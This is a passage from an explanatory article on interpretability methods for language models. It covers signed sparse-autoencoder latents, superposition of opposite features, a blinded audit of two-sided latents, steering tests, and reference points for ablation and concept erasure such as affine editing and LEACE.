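| Gemma2-2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

AbsTopK beat the other SAEs in every row. Its clearest advantage was on Gemma2-2B, where steering lowered the knowledge score by about 1 point instead of 3 or 4. It performed about as well as the difference in means, scoring slightly lower on safety in three of the four rows and slightly higher on knowledge in three. This is a good result for a method that learns its directions without labelled examples, but it isn't evidence of bipolar features, because the test pushes the model only toward safety and doesn't measure the effect of the opposite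 sign.

The direct evidence for a two-ended latent is a single example that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The researchers tested it on pairs of sentences that differed only in that word, which shows that one signed latent can separate the two. But every test sentence was about a man or a woman, and the researchers didn't look for other text that might activate the latent more strongly. We also can't infer from one selected example how many of a dictionary's thousands of latents behave this way.

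### The sign-aware version

AbsTopK always keeps exactly k values, however many concepts a token involves. Wieciech and colleagues at Amazon Web Services wanted each latent to have its own thresholds. They built on the gated SAE, in which a gate determines whether a latent is active and a separate calculation determines how active it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the values of active latents.

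Their version, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, has a gate with three outcomes. It starts from the projection t of x − b onto the latent's decoder direction, then rescales and shifts t to get a gate value π. If π lies between −δ⁻ and δ⁺, two learned thresholds, the latent is off. The researchers call this range the dead zone. Above it, the latent's value is positive, and below it, negative:

- π > δ⁺ gives max(g⁺t + m, 0)
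- π < −δ⁻ gives −max(−g⁻t + m, 0)

Here g⁺, g⁻ and m are also learned. If π = t, both thresholds are 0.5, both g's are 1 and m is 0, then projections of 0.3, 1.2 and −2 become 0, 1.2 and −2. The thresholds determine whether a latent is active, but they aren't subtracted from its value. The researchers found that separate g's for the two signs were unnecessary, and they recommend using the same g for both.

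### How much width can signs save?

Suppose a standard SAE has H latents, one for each feature, and a proportion p of these features form exactly opposite pairs. A sign-aware SAE needs only one latent per pair, so its width is

H(1 − p/2).

With 10,000 features and p = 20%, the 2,000 paired features need 1,000 latents and the other 8,000 need one each, for a total of 9,000. If every feature has an opposite, the dictionary can be half as wide.

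Each sign-aware latent needs three extra parameters, on top of about 2,048 for its decoder direction in the models they tested. The total number of parameters falls if

(1 − p/2)(2048 + 3) < 2048,

which means p > 6/2051, or about 0.29%. Even a few opposite pairs would therefore pay for the extra parameters. This is a much weaker claim than that a dictionary of half the width will do, which strictly requires p = 100%.

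When the data are bipolar, a sign-aware SAE can match a standard one with half as many latents. Wieciech and colleagues tested this on synthetic vectors made from 128 signed axes. A standard gated SAE with 128 latents had an average squared error of 0.0130 and mostly failed to recover the negative amounts. With 256 latents its error fell to 0.00996, and the sign-aware SAE had almost exactly the same error with 128.

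The real activations came from three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The sign-aware dictionary had 16,384 latents, and the standard gated one had 32,768. The table compares the two dictionaries at an average of 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains, and a dead latent has stopped activating.

| Model and place | Change in R² | Change in share of dead latents |
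|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −0.735 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.349 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −0.820 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.622 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 |

In the three places with a gain, the half-width dictionary was at least as good at every sparsity level tested. It was slightly worse in the other three, and with more active latents its deficit at the attention outputs grew to 0.011 in Pythia and 0.025 in SmolLM3. In SmolLM3's residual stream, even a standard dictionary of the same width did better, with a higher R² and fewer dead latents.

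"Half-width" is a little misleading because the smaller, sign-aware dictionary had almost twice as many working latents as the standard one at Pythia's MLP output (last column). There, 73.7% of the standard dictionary's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use, while nearly all of the 16,384 sign-aware latents were alive. The standard design also had about 8,600 live latents at half width. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of the dictionary instead of from merging opposites.

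Signed values alone were not enough there either. AbsTopK at full width had no dead latents but an R² of only 0.666, compared with 0.711 for the standard gated SAE and 0.741 for the full-width sign-aware one. This ranking conflicts with the general claim that allowing negative values improves reconstruction. The encoders also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signed values.

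The full-width sign-aware SAE also failed in SmolLM3's residual stream, where its R² was about zero, no better than predicting the average activation. The other designs reached at least 0.99. Training generally became unstable once it started to adjust the thresholds. None of the runs collapsed when the researchers also reset the thresholds of dead latents, so the failure is weak evidence against signed values themselves.

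### The case for one-sided latents

Forbidding negative values is right for a concept like pirate talk. If a latent for pirate talk can be negative, the concept leaves the negative values unused, and training may use them for anything that reduces the reconstruction error.

A standard SAE keeps unrelated meanings apart. If the network stores legal language and birds in opposite directions along one line, the SAE gives each its own latent. Researchers can then name the two separately and switch off the legal latent without affecting the bird latent.

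Requiring features to be non-negative can also make a solution more definite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added this constraint to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar representations, in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. The features became sparser, easier to separate and more useful for classification, and fewer than 10% were active for any one input. They also proved results about when the method can recover a definite set of features.

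For example, suppose two inputs have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The dot products stay the same, so an objective that depends only on them scores both solutions equally. The non-negativity constraint rules out the rotated solution because it contains a negative number. However, contrastive learning shapes the representation itself, while an SAE has to describe one that already exists, and the network may not have built it from non-negative amounts.

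It is also easier to correct a standard SAE that splits an axis than a signed SAE that puts two unrelated concepts on one latent. Researchers can find a split axis by searching for pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions, as Sun and colleagues did, and then rejoin them. Such a search can't reveal two unrelated concepts on one latent, because that latent's decoder direction looks the same as that of a true axis.

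### Opposite signs, not necessarily opposite meanings

Reconstruction error can't show whether two features have opposite meanings, because it depends only on the geometry of their directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calculates this error for two equally common features that never occur together. If the cosine between their directions is c, with c at or below zero, the best single signed direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites and half for perpendicular features. Training therefore favors merging opposite directions, and it would merge legal language and birds as readily as praise and blame if the network stored them in opposite directions. When a dictionary has too few latents, training may even merge directions that aren't exact opposites, losing some accuracy in order to cover more features.

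Neither low error nor frequent use of both signs proves that a latent has opposite meanings at its two ends. In the half-width dictionaries, the share of latents with enough positive and negative activity to measure ranged from 8% to 77%. The researchers treat this share as a measure of used capacity, and their later blinded audit rarely found opposite meanings.

The same caution applies to opposite pairs in standard SAEs. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to track facts about casinos at one end and a search for a buyer at the other. In a different text, the same pair tracked healthcare and a press conference. Steering toward one end moved the output toward the topic that end tracked in the current text. When a language-model judge compared the output with examples from other texts, it usually failed to identify which end the output matched. Such a line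 may help the model distinguish two topics in the current text, in which case neither end has a fixed meaning.

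## Can the two ends of one feature carry unrelated meanings?

A network can save a dimension by storing two unrelated concepts in opposite directions, but it then makes an error whenever both concepts are present. Small networks trained on artificial data often store concepts this way. In language models, the evidence comes mostly from sparse autoencoders and is harder to interpret.

### Two concepts in one number

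Suppose a network has only one number left to record two things about a text. Let f₁ be 1 if the text contains legal language and 0 otherwise, and define f₂ the same way for mentions of birds. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, and a later layer reads f₁ back as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Text | f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lease | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
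| A note on herons | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A lease that protects nesting birds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one end of a feature represents legal text and the other represents birds, errors occur only in texts that contain both, because the two concepts cancel out and a later layer detects neither. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in 0.01 × 0.01 of them, or one text in 10,000. Among legal texts alone, the error rate rises to one in 100, since 1% of them also mention birds.

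Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare this arrangement, in which two concepts share one number, with one that uses the number only for the first concept and always reads the second as absent. If each concept occurs with probability p, the total expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it. Sharing therefore gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, for example, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

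This works only if the two concepts point in opposite directions. If the network stored f₁ + f₂ instead, the lease and the note on herons would both give 1, and no later layer could distinguish them.

The ReLU is also essential, because Shi and colleagues show that a linear formula for f₁ can explain at most half of its variance, however rare the two concepts are. The best such formula is p + h/2, which gives 0.51 for the lease, 0.01 for the recipe and −0.49 for the note on herons. But a linear classifier needs only a cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0.25 this formula sorts every text in the table correctly except the lease with the birds. Someone who checks only the accuracy of a probe for legal language can therefore see an excellent result and miss that the texts with the lowest scores are all about birds.

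### Opposite pairs in trained toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn this arrangement by themselves. Their artificial inputs were lists of feature values x. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuilt it as

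x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs and did not store the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five features in a pentagon.

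The loss explains why opposite directions are attractive. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. In a network without the ReLU, its effect on the estimate of feature j adds an error of (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², which is the same for a dot product of −1 as for +1. With the ReLU, the error is

ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

If bⱼ is zero, a negative dot product causes no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Sharing causes error only when several features are active together, which seldom happens if features are rare.

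This argument does not depend on what the features mean. The features were independent random numbers, so no pair could be opposites in meaning. In a version with three features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated that the arrangement with the lowest error depended on how rare the features were and how important the third was.

Opposites should also be well suited to sharing a feature, since they don't occur together. For example, a pressure reading is never both too high and too low. But a concept has at most a few opposites, while there may be thousands of concepts that it rarely occurs with. If a large network pairs concepts only to save space, most pairs should be unrelated.

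When more features share a plane, the negative end of one can carry several meanings at once. Shi and colleagues describe three features at 120-degree angles in a plane. Each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, and the ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. If the three features are law, birds and cooking, the negative of the law direction is an equal mix of birds and cooking. In a regular pentagon, two of the other four features have a projection of −0.81 on any given direction, and two have a projection of +0.31. A negative bias b can remove the interference from the positive projections. A feature in a pentagon therefore has no single opposite, but its negative end still overlaps with two other features.

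Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers have to find the features in a language model, whereas in a toy model they choose the features and can read their directions from W.

### A blinded audit of two-sided latents

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes the most careful test of whether the two sides of a signed latent have opposite meanings. The researchers sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six half-width dictionaries for Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They fixed the random seed before looking at any text.

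They collected 12 passages for each side of a latent: eight in which that side was most active and four chosen at random from the others in which it was active. Each passage showed the activating token, highlighted, with up to 31 tokens before and after it. The researchers removed the activation values and any labels identifying the side. Two large language models then judged the passages independently, each with its own random order and random swaps of the positive and negative sides. Each model described both sides, then chose one of four verdicts: coherent opposition, same subject but not opposed, unrelated, or indeterminate.

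The judges also received several kinds of control without knowing which items these were:

- 30 random pairings, with the two sides taken from different latents
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK dictionaries
- 30 pairs of latents from ordinary gated SAEs, matched so that their decoder directions were as nearly opposite as possible
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent
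- 10 items with a known answer

The two judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.50, halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Both judges correctly identified all four clear opposites among the items with known answers.

They found coherent opposition in 2 of the 135 sign-aware latents with a consensus verdict, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4.7%. The most common verdict was "unrelated":

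| Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents | 64% |
| Random pairings | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Near-opposite pairs of ordinary latents | 63% |

The differences between these figures are not statistically significant. Before the audit, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their latents would do better than random pairings, but the results did not support it.

There were rare exceptions, such as a latent in Pythia-1B's residual stream that responded to concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. Both judges independently described this contrast. It is a real axis, though a researcher would be unlikely to choose it in advance for a steering experiment.

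Wieciech and colleagues say that, in hindsight, this is to be expected from the training objective, which favours pairing features that rarely occur together, whether or not a person would call them opposites. The reasoning is similar to that for the toy models, except that here the autoencoder does the pairing.

### What the audit can and can't tell us

Judges may call the two sides of a latent "unrelated" because each has a clear meaning and the meanings have nothing in common, as with law and birds, or because one side has no clear meaning. The second case must be common, because both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the latents. Even when all the passages came from the same side of one latent, the judges saw a relation in only 75% of the items. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates how many latents have two clear, unrelated meanings.

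The low rate of opposition is harder to explain away. Even if both true axes were among the 36% of latents that the judges could interpret, they would make up only about 4% of that group. The upper end of the confidence interval is also low, at 4.7%.

But the comparison with random pairings is weak evidence that the true axes are accidents. None of the 30 random pairings contained an opposition, but a sample of that size would contain none nearly two thirds of the time even if the underlying rate were 1.5%. The result therefore fits both a rate of 1.5% and a rate of almost zero. Two sides chosen at random from thousands should hardly ever form a real contrast, so this test could easily have missed a small excess of true axes.

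The audit also used half-width dictionaries, and larger ones might merge fewer features that aren't exact opposites. The models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and all activations came from middle layers.

The audit describes a dictionary's latents, which aren't necessarily the network's features. If a signed latent has law on one side and birds on the other, the network may store the two in opposite directions, or the autoencoder may have forced two roughly perpendicular features onto one line. The pairs from ordinary gated SAEs help distinguish these explanations, because those dictionaries can't put two features on one latent. Judges called 63% of these pairs unrelated too. To the extent that their decoder directions were opposite, this suggests that the network itself places unrelated content in opposite directions.

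The same paper tested merging in a toy setting, with opposite pairs of features in a plane. When only one pair was active at a time, the sign-aware SAE could represent a pair with a single latent. When two or more of 16 pairs were active together, fewer than 5% of the pairs were represented by a single latent, although some information about the signs remained. Real activations presumably contain many features at once, so many of the latents that the judges found hard to interpret may be imperfect mixtures rather than pairs of concepts.

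### How many latents use both signs?

Wieciech and colleagues also counted two-sided latents without interpreting them. The first two columns below show how many of all the working latents in the full-width dictionaries use the two signs fairly evenly (an imbalance score below 0.3). The last column uses the earlier factor-of-three rule and covers only the 64 latents with the largest activations in one sign-aware dictionary per site.

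| Site | Sign-aware latents | AbsTopK latents | Bipolar among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 5% | 94% | 0 or 1 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 7% | 65% | 12 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 9% | 87% | 5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 29% | 93% | 0 or 1 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 12% | 64% | 3 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 1% | 86% | 0 or 1 |

The last row tells us little about the sign-aware design, because that dictionary failed to reconstruct its activations.

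On the same activations from Pythia's MLP output, 5% of sign-aware latents used both signs evenly, compared with 94% of AbsTopK latents. How often a latent uses both signs therefore depends heavily on the dictionary's design, so we can't take either figure as the share of two-ended features in the network. Although far more AbsTopK latents used both signs evenly, the judges found them no more coherent than sign-aware latents.

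Across whole dictionaries, latents that used both signs evenly were most common at SmolLM3's MLP output, but among the strongest latents, they were most common at the attention outputs.

Most of the strongest latents used mainly one sign. For example, one positive-only latent in Pythia-1B responded just after the boundary between two articles, and one negative-only latent responded to progressive criticism of corporate education reform. A negative-only latent is an ordinary one-sided feature whose decoder direction points the other way. Multiplying both the direction and the activation by −1 would make it positive-only, so the negative sign doesn't mean that the latent represents the absence of something.

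The paper describes two of the bipolar latents in detail. One, at Pythia's attention output, responded on its positive side to passages about education-reform campaign groups, and on its negative side to passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch and to corporate boilerplate. The other, at SmolLM3's MLP output, separated the ends of clauses in expository prose from the middle of a speaker's turn in dialogue. The second is arguably a contrast of style, but the first is not an opposition in any ordinary sense. These examples are weaker evidence than the audit, because the researchers selected them and an AI assistant wrote the descriptions while able to see which latent it was describing.

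### Pushing one latent both ways

The same latents looked much more like true axes when the researchers intervened on them. They took 146 of the 150 latents and set each one to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, in 12 new passages. After each edit they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token had changed. Let Δ₊ be the list of changes after the strongest positive push and Δ₋ the list after the strongest negative push. The sign-consistency score is

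−correlation(Δ₊, Δ₋).

It is 1 if the two pushes have exactly opposite effects across the vocabulary, and −1 if they have the same effect.

| What the researchers pushed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-aware latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with pushes of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
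| Near-opposite pairs of ordinary latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The average over all sign-aware latents was 0.83, and the effect usually grew steadily from one end of the range to the other. The edits barely changed the model's overall prediction error.

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a signed latent can steer a model in both directions even when a reader can't name an opposition between its two ends. The two-way steering is to be expected if a later layer adds up its inputs, because reversing the change to the latent then reverses its effect, whatever the direction means.

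This is clearest at the last layer. If we ignore the final normalisation step, the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Adding a·d to λ changes the log-probability of y by a(d·γ(y)), minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting a·d changes it by −a(d·γ(y)), minus another such constant. Correlation ignores these constants, so the score is exactly 1 for every direction that affects the relative probabilities of tokens, including the law-and-birds direction, the pirate direction and a random one.

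The pirate direction can get a high score even if subtracting it has no noticeable effect. Suppose that adding the vector raises the log-probability of "Arr" by 3 relative to every other word, and subtracting it lowers it by 3. If "Arr" had a probability of one in a million, subtraction makes it about one in 20 million. Nobody reading the output would notice, and there is still no opposite of pirate talk. The score is 1 because it measures changes in log-probability, so making a very unlikely word less likely counts as much as making it more likely by the same amount.

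In the middle layers, where the researchers made their edits, the response isn't exactly linear. We can again split each list of changes into an odd and an even part. If the two parts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the score is

(O − E) / (O + E),

where O and E are the variances of the odd and even parts. A score of 0.83 means that the odd part has about 11 times the variance of the even part. A score of −0.42, in the middle of the range for random directions, means that the even part has about 2.4 times the variance of the odd part.

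Linearity alone would therefore give a score near 1 for small enough pushes in almost any direction. The random directions scored below zero because these pushes were too large for the linear approximation to hold. Most random directions probably have little specific effect on later layers, so their main effect is a general disturbance that is similar for both signs. The latents' directions had a much larger specific effect from pushes of the same size.

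This finding is still useful, because the score would have been about 0 if only one sign had worked, as with the cheese vector in the maze. Most of these latents kept working when the researchers pushed them through zero. But that shows only that later layers respond to the direction in a graded way, which they could do whether its two ends carry unrelated features or one feature and its absence. It would help to calculate the same score for ordinary one-sided latents pushed below zero. If they also scored about 0.8, the test couldn't identify two-ended features.

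Pairs of ordinary latents scored below zero, which is harder to interpret. If two decoder directions are exact opposites, raising one latent adds the same vector to the activation as lowering the other, so the pair should behave just like a single signed latent. The matching procedure picked the most nearly opposite partner available, but perhaps that partner often wasn't very opposite. In that case, the low scores reflect poor matches more than any advantage of signed latents.

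### One chosen latent against a sample

The man-and-woman latent in *AbsTopK* can be a true axis even if the audit is right that such axes are rare. If only 1.5% of the 12,288 latents in the AbsTopK dictionary for GPT-2 small were true axes, there would still be about 180, more than enough for a researcher to find a convincing example. The 1.5% rate comes from other models and a different design, so this calculation only illustrates scale.

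The two tests also used different text. The first ran the AbsTopK latent on matched sentences about a man or a woman, and the second showed judges natural passages that activated each latent. A latent could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might be slightly positive for "man" and slightly negative for "woman", but much more strongly positive for tax law and negative for recipes. The matched sentences would show a clean gender axis, while the judges would see two unrelated topics.

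A judge might also miss a real axis because it is too abstract to name from 12 passages on each side, especially in small models whose latents are often unclear. Both judges found the subtle contrast between concrete and abstract plural nouns, but we don't know how many equally subtle contrasts they missed. This kind of audit should work well for gender, sentiment or temperature, because a reader would recognise the opposition at once.

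The audit is therefore the better guide to what a randomly chosen two-sided latent will look like, at least in small models. We can't infer much from it about directions that researchers build from two sets of opposed examples, such as the sentiment and truth directions, because a difference in means starts from a contrast that a person chose, and nobody designed the latents to separate opposites.

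### Neurons and singular vectors

Besides SAEs, single neurons and singular vectors of weight matrices can give directions with two ends, because a neuron's value and the projection onto a singular vector can each be positive or negative. In both cases, the two ends can easily have unrelated meanings, even when the network doesn't store anything in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs, and that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean feature. Packing too many features into too few dimensions is one possible cause. Shi and colleagues point out another. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features at right angles, but rotated by 45 degrees from the neurons:

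n₁ = 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and n₂ = 0.71(f₁ + f₂).

If f₁ is legal language and f₂ is birds, the first neuron has law at its positive end and birds at its negative end, just like h in the first example. But this layer has lost no information, so a later layer can recover f₁ exactly by computing 0.71(n₁ + n₂), even for the lease that protects nesting birds. The two meanings have separate directions, and they share a neuron only because those directions don't line up with the neuron axes.

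Whether a neuron's output has a negative end depends on the network's design. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative. In the gated MLP blocks of Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be large with either sign. A researcher describing such a neuron should look at its strongest positive and strongest negative examples separately, because a single description of both would blur the two meanings if they are unrelated, or hide the opposition if they are opposites.

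The decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits a weight matrix M into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, ordered by strength. Their signs are arbitrary, as with principal components. The input directions must be perpendicular to each other, and so must the output directions, which can create contrasts that the network doesn't use.

Suppose a matrix does only two things. It writes a vector a₁ when its input contains the legal direction b₁, and a₂ when its input contains the bird direction b₂:

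M = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ.

If all four vectors have length 1, a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, and b₁ and b₂ have a cosine of 0.2, then the input singular vectors are multiples of b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂ rather than of b₁ and b₂. Their strengths are about 1.10 and 0.89. The second has legal language at one end and birds at the other, even though the matrix processes the two separately. If one association were much stronger than the other, the singular vectors would lie close to b₁ and b₂ and be easier to interpret.

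The words at the two ends of a singular vector could therefore look like one feature with unrelated ends when they actually come from two one-sided features that the decomposition has subtracted from each other. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to check whether law and birds can both be present in the activation without cancelling out. They can't in the one-number example, but they can in this matrix and in the rotated pair of neurons.

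## Is zero the neutral value when a direction is removed?

Directional ablation sets every activation's projection onto the removed direction to zero. In the invented table of sentences about films, pirates and herons, this hardly changed ordinary sentences, because they already scored about zero. In a real network, ordinary sentences may not score near zero. Marshall and colleagues point out that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none", and that typical activations often lie far from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero.

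### Absence at 5, presence at 9

Suppose texts without a concept have a projection of 5 and texts with it have a projection of 9. Lowering the second group by 4 would remove the concept, but ablation lowers it by 9, to 0. It also lowers the first group by 5, although those texts contained nothing to remove. Both groups end up 5 below where texts without the concept started, which is more than the 4 that separated the groups.

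The effect of this overshoot depends on what lies below 5. On a sentiment axis with negative text at 1, neutral text at 5 and positive text at 9, a projection of 0 is more negative than the average negative text, so an edit meant to remove sentiment would make all text negative. If the direction represents pirate talk, there may be no text near 0, and we can't predict what the model will do there. If legal language lies at 9 and birds at 1, ablating the direction to remove legal language would make every text mention birds.

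### Putting the reference point back

Marshall and colleagues avoid the overshoot by measuring from a reference point v₀ instead of from the origin. Any activation x equals v₀ plus the difference x − v₀. The amount of the concept is then the part of this difference that lies along d:

d·(x − v₀) = d·x − d·v₀.

Subtracting that amount of d from x gives

x′ = x − (d·x)d + (d·v₀)d.

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the last term adds the reference point's component along d. If d = (1, 0), x = (9, 1) and v₀ = (5, 2), the result is (5, 1). The second coordinate of v₀ has no effect because only the projection of v₀ onto d is used.

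The new measure of the concept is an affine function of x, which is a linear function plus a constant, here −5. A strictly linear measure has no constant, so an activation of zero contains none of the concept, and doubling an activation doubles the amount. With the constant, a projection of 10 represents an amount of 5, and doubling the activation raises the amount to 15. Marshall and colleagues note that most work on the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify whether a "direction" means a linear or an affine function.

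Their method, affine concept editing, also lets the researcher choose how much of the concept to put back. It takes the average activation without the behaviour, μ₋, as the reference point and adds a multiple α of the full difference in means:

x′ = x − (d·x)d + (d·μ₋)d + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

They derived this by requiring the edited activations to match, along d, the average without the behaviour when α = 0 and the average with it when α = 1. In the example, the new projection is 5 + 4α.

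| Edit | Text that started at 5 | Text that started at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference in means | 9 | 13 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate, then add the difference in means | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 9 | 9 |

With addition alone, the result depends on the starting point. Ablation followed by addition leaves both texts at 4, slightly below the value that marks the concept as absent, even though the procedure is supposed to produce the concept.

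The study tested refusal in ten open models. The affine edit controlled refusal more consistently across types of prompt than addition did, though not perfectly. On one recurrent model, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text. The researchers inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in that model. We would expect this if the value that represents absence were far from zero, but the result covers only one model and one behaviour. Plain ablation has worked on several transformers, so zero is sometimes close enough to that value.

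The researcher has to choose the formula's reference point, and a poor choice causes a new problem. If the contrasting examples for sentiment are negative reviews, μ₋ has a projection of 1, and setting α to 0 makes every text negative. To remove sentiment by setting α to 0, the researcher needs a reference point taken from neutral examples. With negative reviews as the reference, α = 0.5 gives neutral text only if neutral lies halfway between the poles.

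### The same choice for heads and neurons

Researchers must choose a replacement value whenever they switch off part of a network to find out what it does. Zero ablation replaces the output of an attention head or neuron with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which used this method, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of examples, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

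*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses a scale on which a unit's values for two contrasting inputs are +1 and −1. If the unit's value is 9 when a concept is present and 5 when it is absent, zero lies at −3.5 on this scale, far outside the range between the two inputs. Zero would be neutral only if the midpoint of the two values were zero, which is rarely true of units that specialise in a task. An average isn't necessarily the value for absence either. Mean ablation sets this unit to the midpoint, 7, if the examples are balanced, and to 5.4 if only a tenth of them contain the concept.

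Moving texts to the midpoint between those with a concept and those without it works if we only want to make the two kinds indistinguishable. It is an odd way to remove the concept, because texts that never contained it now contain half of it.

### Erasure by repeated projection

Concept erasure aims to make texts indistinguishable in this sense. Researchers use it, for example, to stop a classifier from relying on gender or to test whether a model needs a piece of information. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential early method, iterative null-space projection. The method trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what remains until the classifiers fail.

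"Null It Out" applied iterative nullspace projection to GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left a linear classifier with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection.

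The method takes many rounds because it removes the directions that classifiers use, which can differ from the difference in means. For example, if two class averages differ by (2, 2) and a classifier uses only the less noisy first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 2) that the next classifier can use. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the averages equal in one step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing the difference in means with a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

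### Equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one step can suffice. They proved that no linear predictor of a concept can do better than a constant predictor if and only if every class has the same average activation. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every activation, such as "60% likely to be female".

If all classes have the same average activation and the loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor. Replacing each activation with its class average cannraise a linear predictor's average loss. Since the class averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same answer for every example, so some constant predictor does at least as well as the original. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant predictor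 lowers its cross-entropy.

The theorem covers convex measures of error, which don't include accuracy. Suppose one class has projections of −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six examples correctly. Training a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss would not produce this cut-off, because the best weight here is zero.

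Equal averages also mean that every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the class labels. Many edits achieve this, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the affine one that changes the activations least in average squared distance. For two classes with a difference in means δ, an overall average μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it is

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

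The edit reads the concept with w, much as a linear probe would, and removes it along δ. With more classes, the general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, rescales it with W so that all directions have equal variance, uses P to keep only the part that covaries with the labels, and undoes the rescaling with W⁺. It then subtracts the result from x.

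An example from their appendix shows the benefit of reading and writing with different vectors. Its two variables, which we can call topic and gender, are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first coordinate stores topic, and the second stores topic plus gender. The averages for the two genders differ only in the second coordinate, so ablation sets that coordinate to zero, which also deletes its information about topic. LEACE estimates gender as the second coordinate minus the first and subtracts only that estimate from the second coordinate, so both coordinates end up equal to topic. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for ablation.

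### Why LEACE keeps the overall average

LEACE is affine because its formula includes the mean activation, μ. The average squared change in the activations has two parts, one from changes in how they vary around their mean and one from any shift in the mean. A constant term affects only the shift, so the best constant leaves the mean unchanged.

We can compare this with the earlier edits if half of the texts are at 5, half are at 9, and nothing else varies along the direction.

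| Edit | New projection of every text | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0 | 53 |
| Affine edit toward absence | 5 | 8 |
| LEACE | 7 | 4 |

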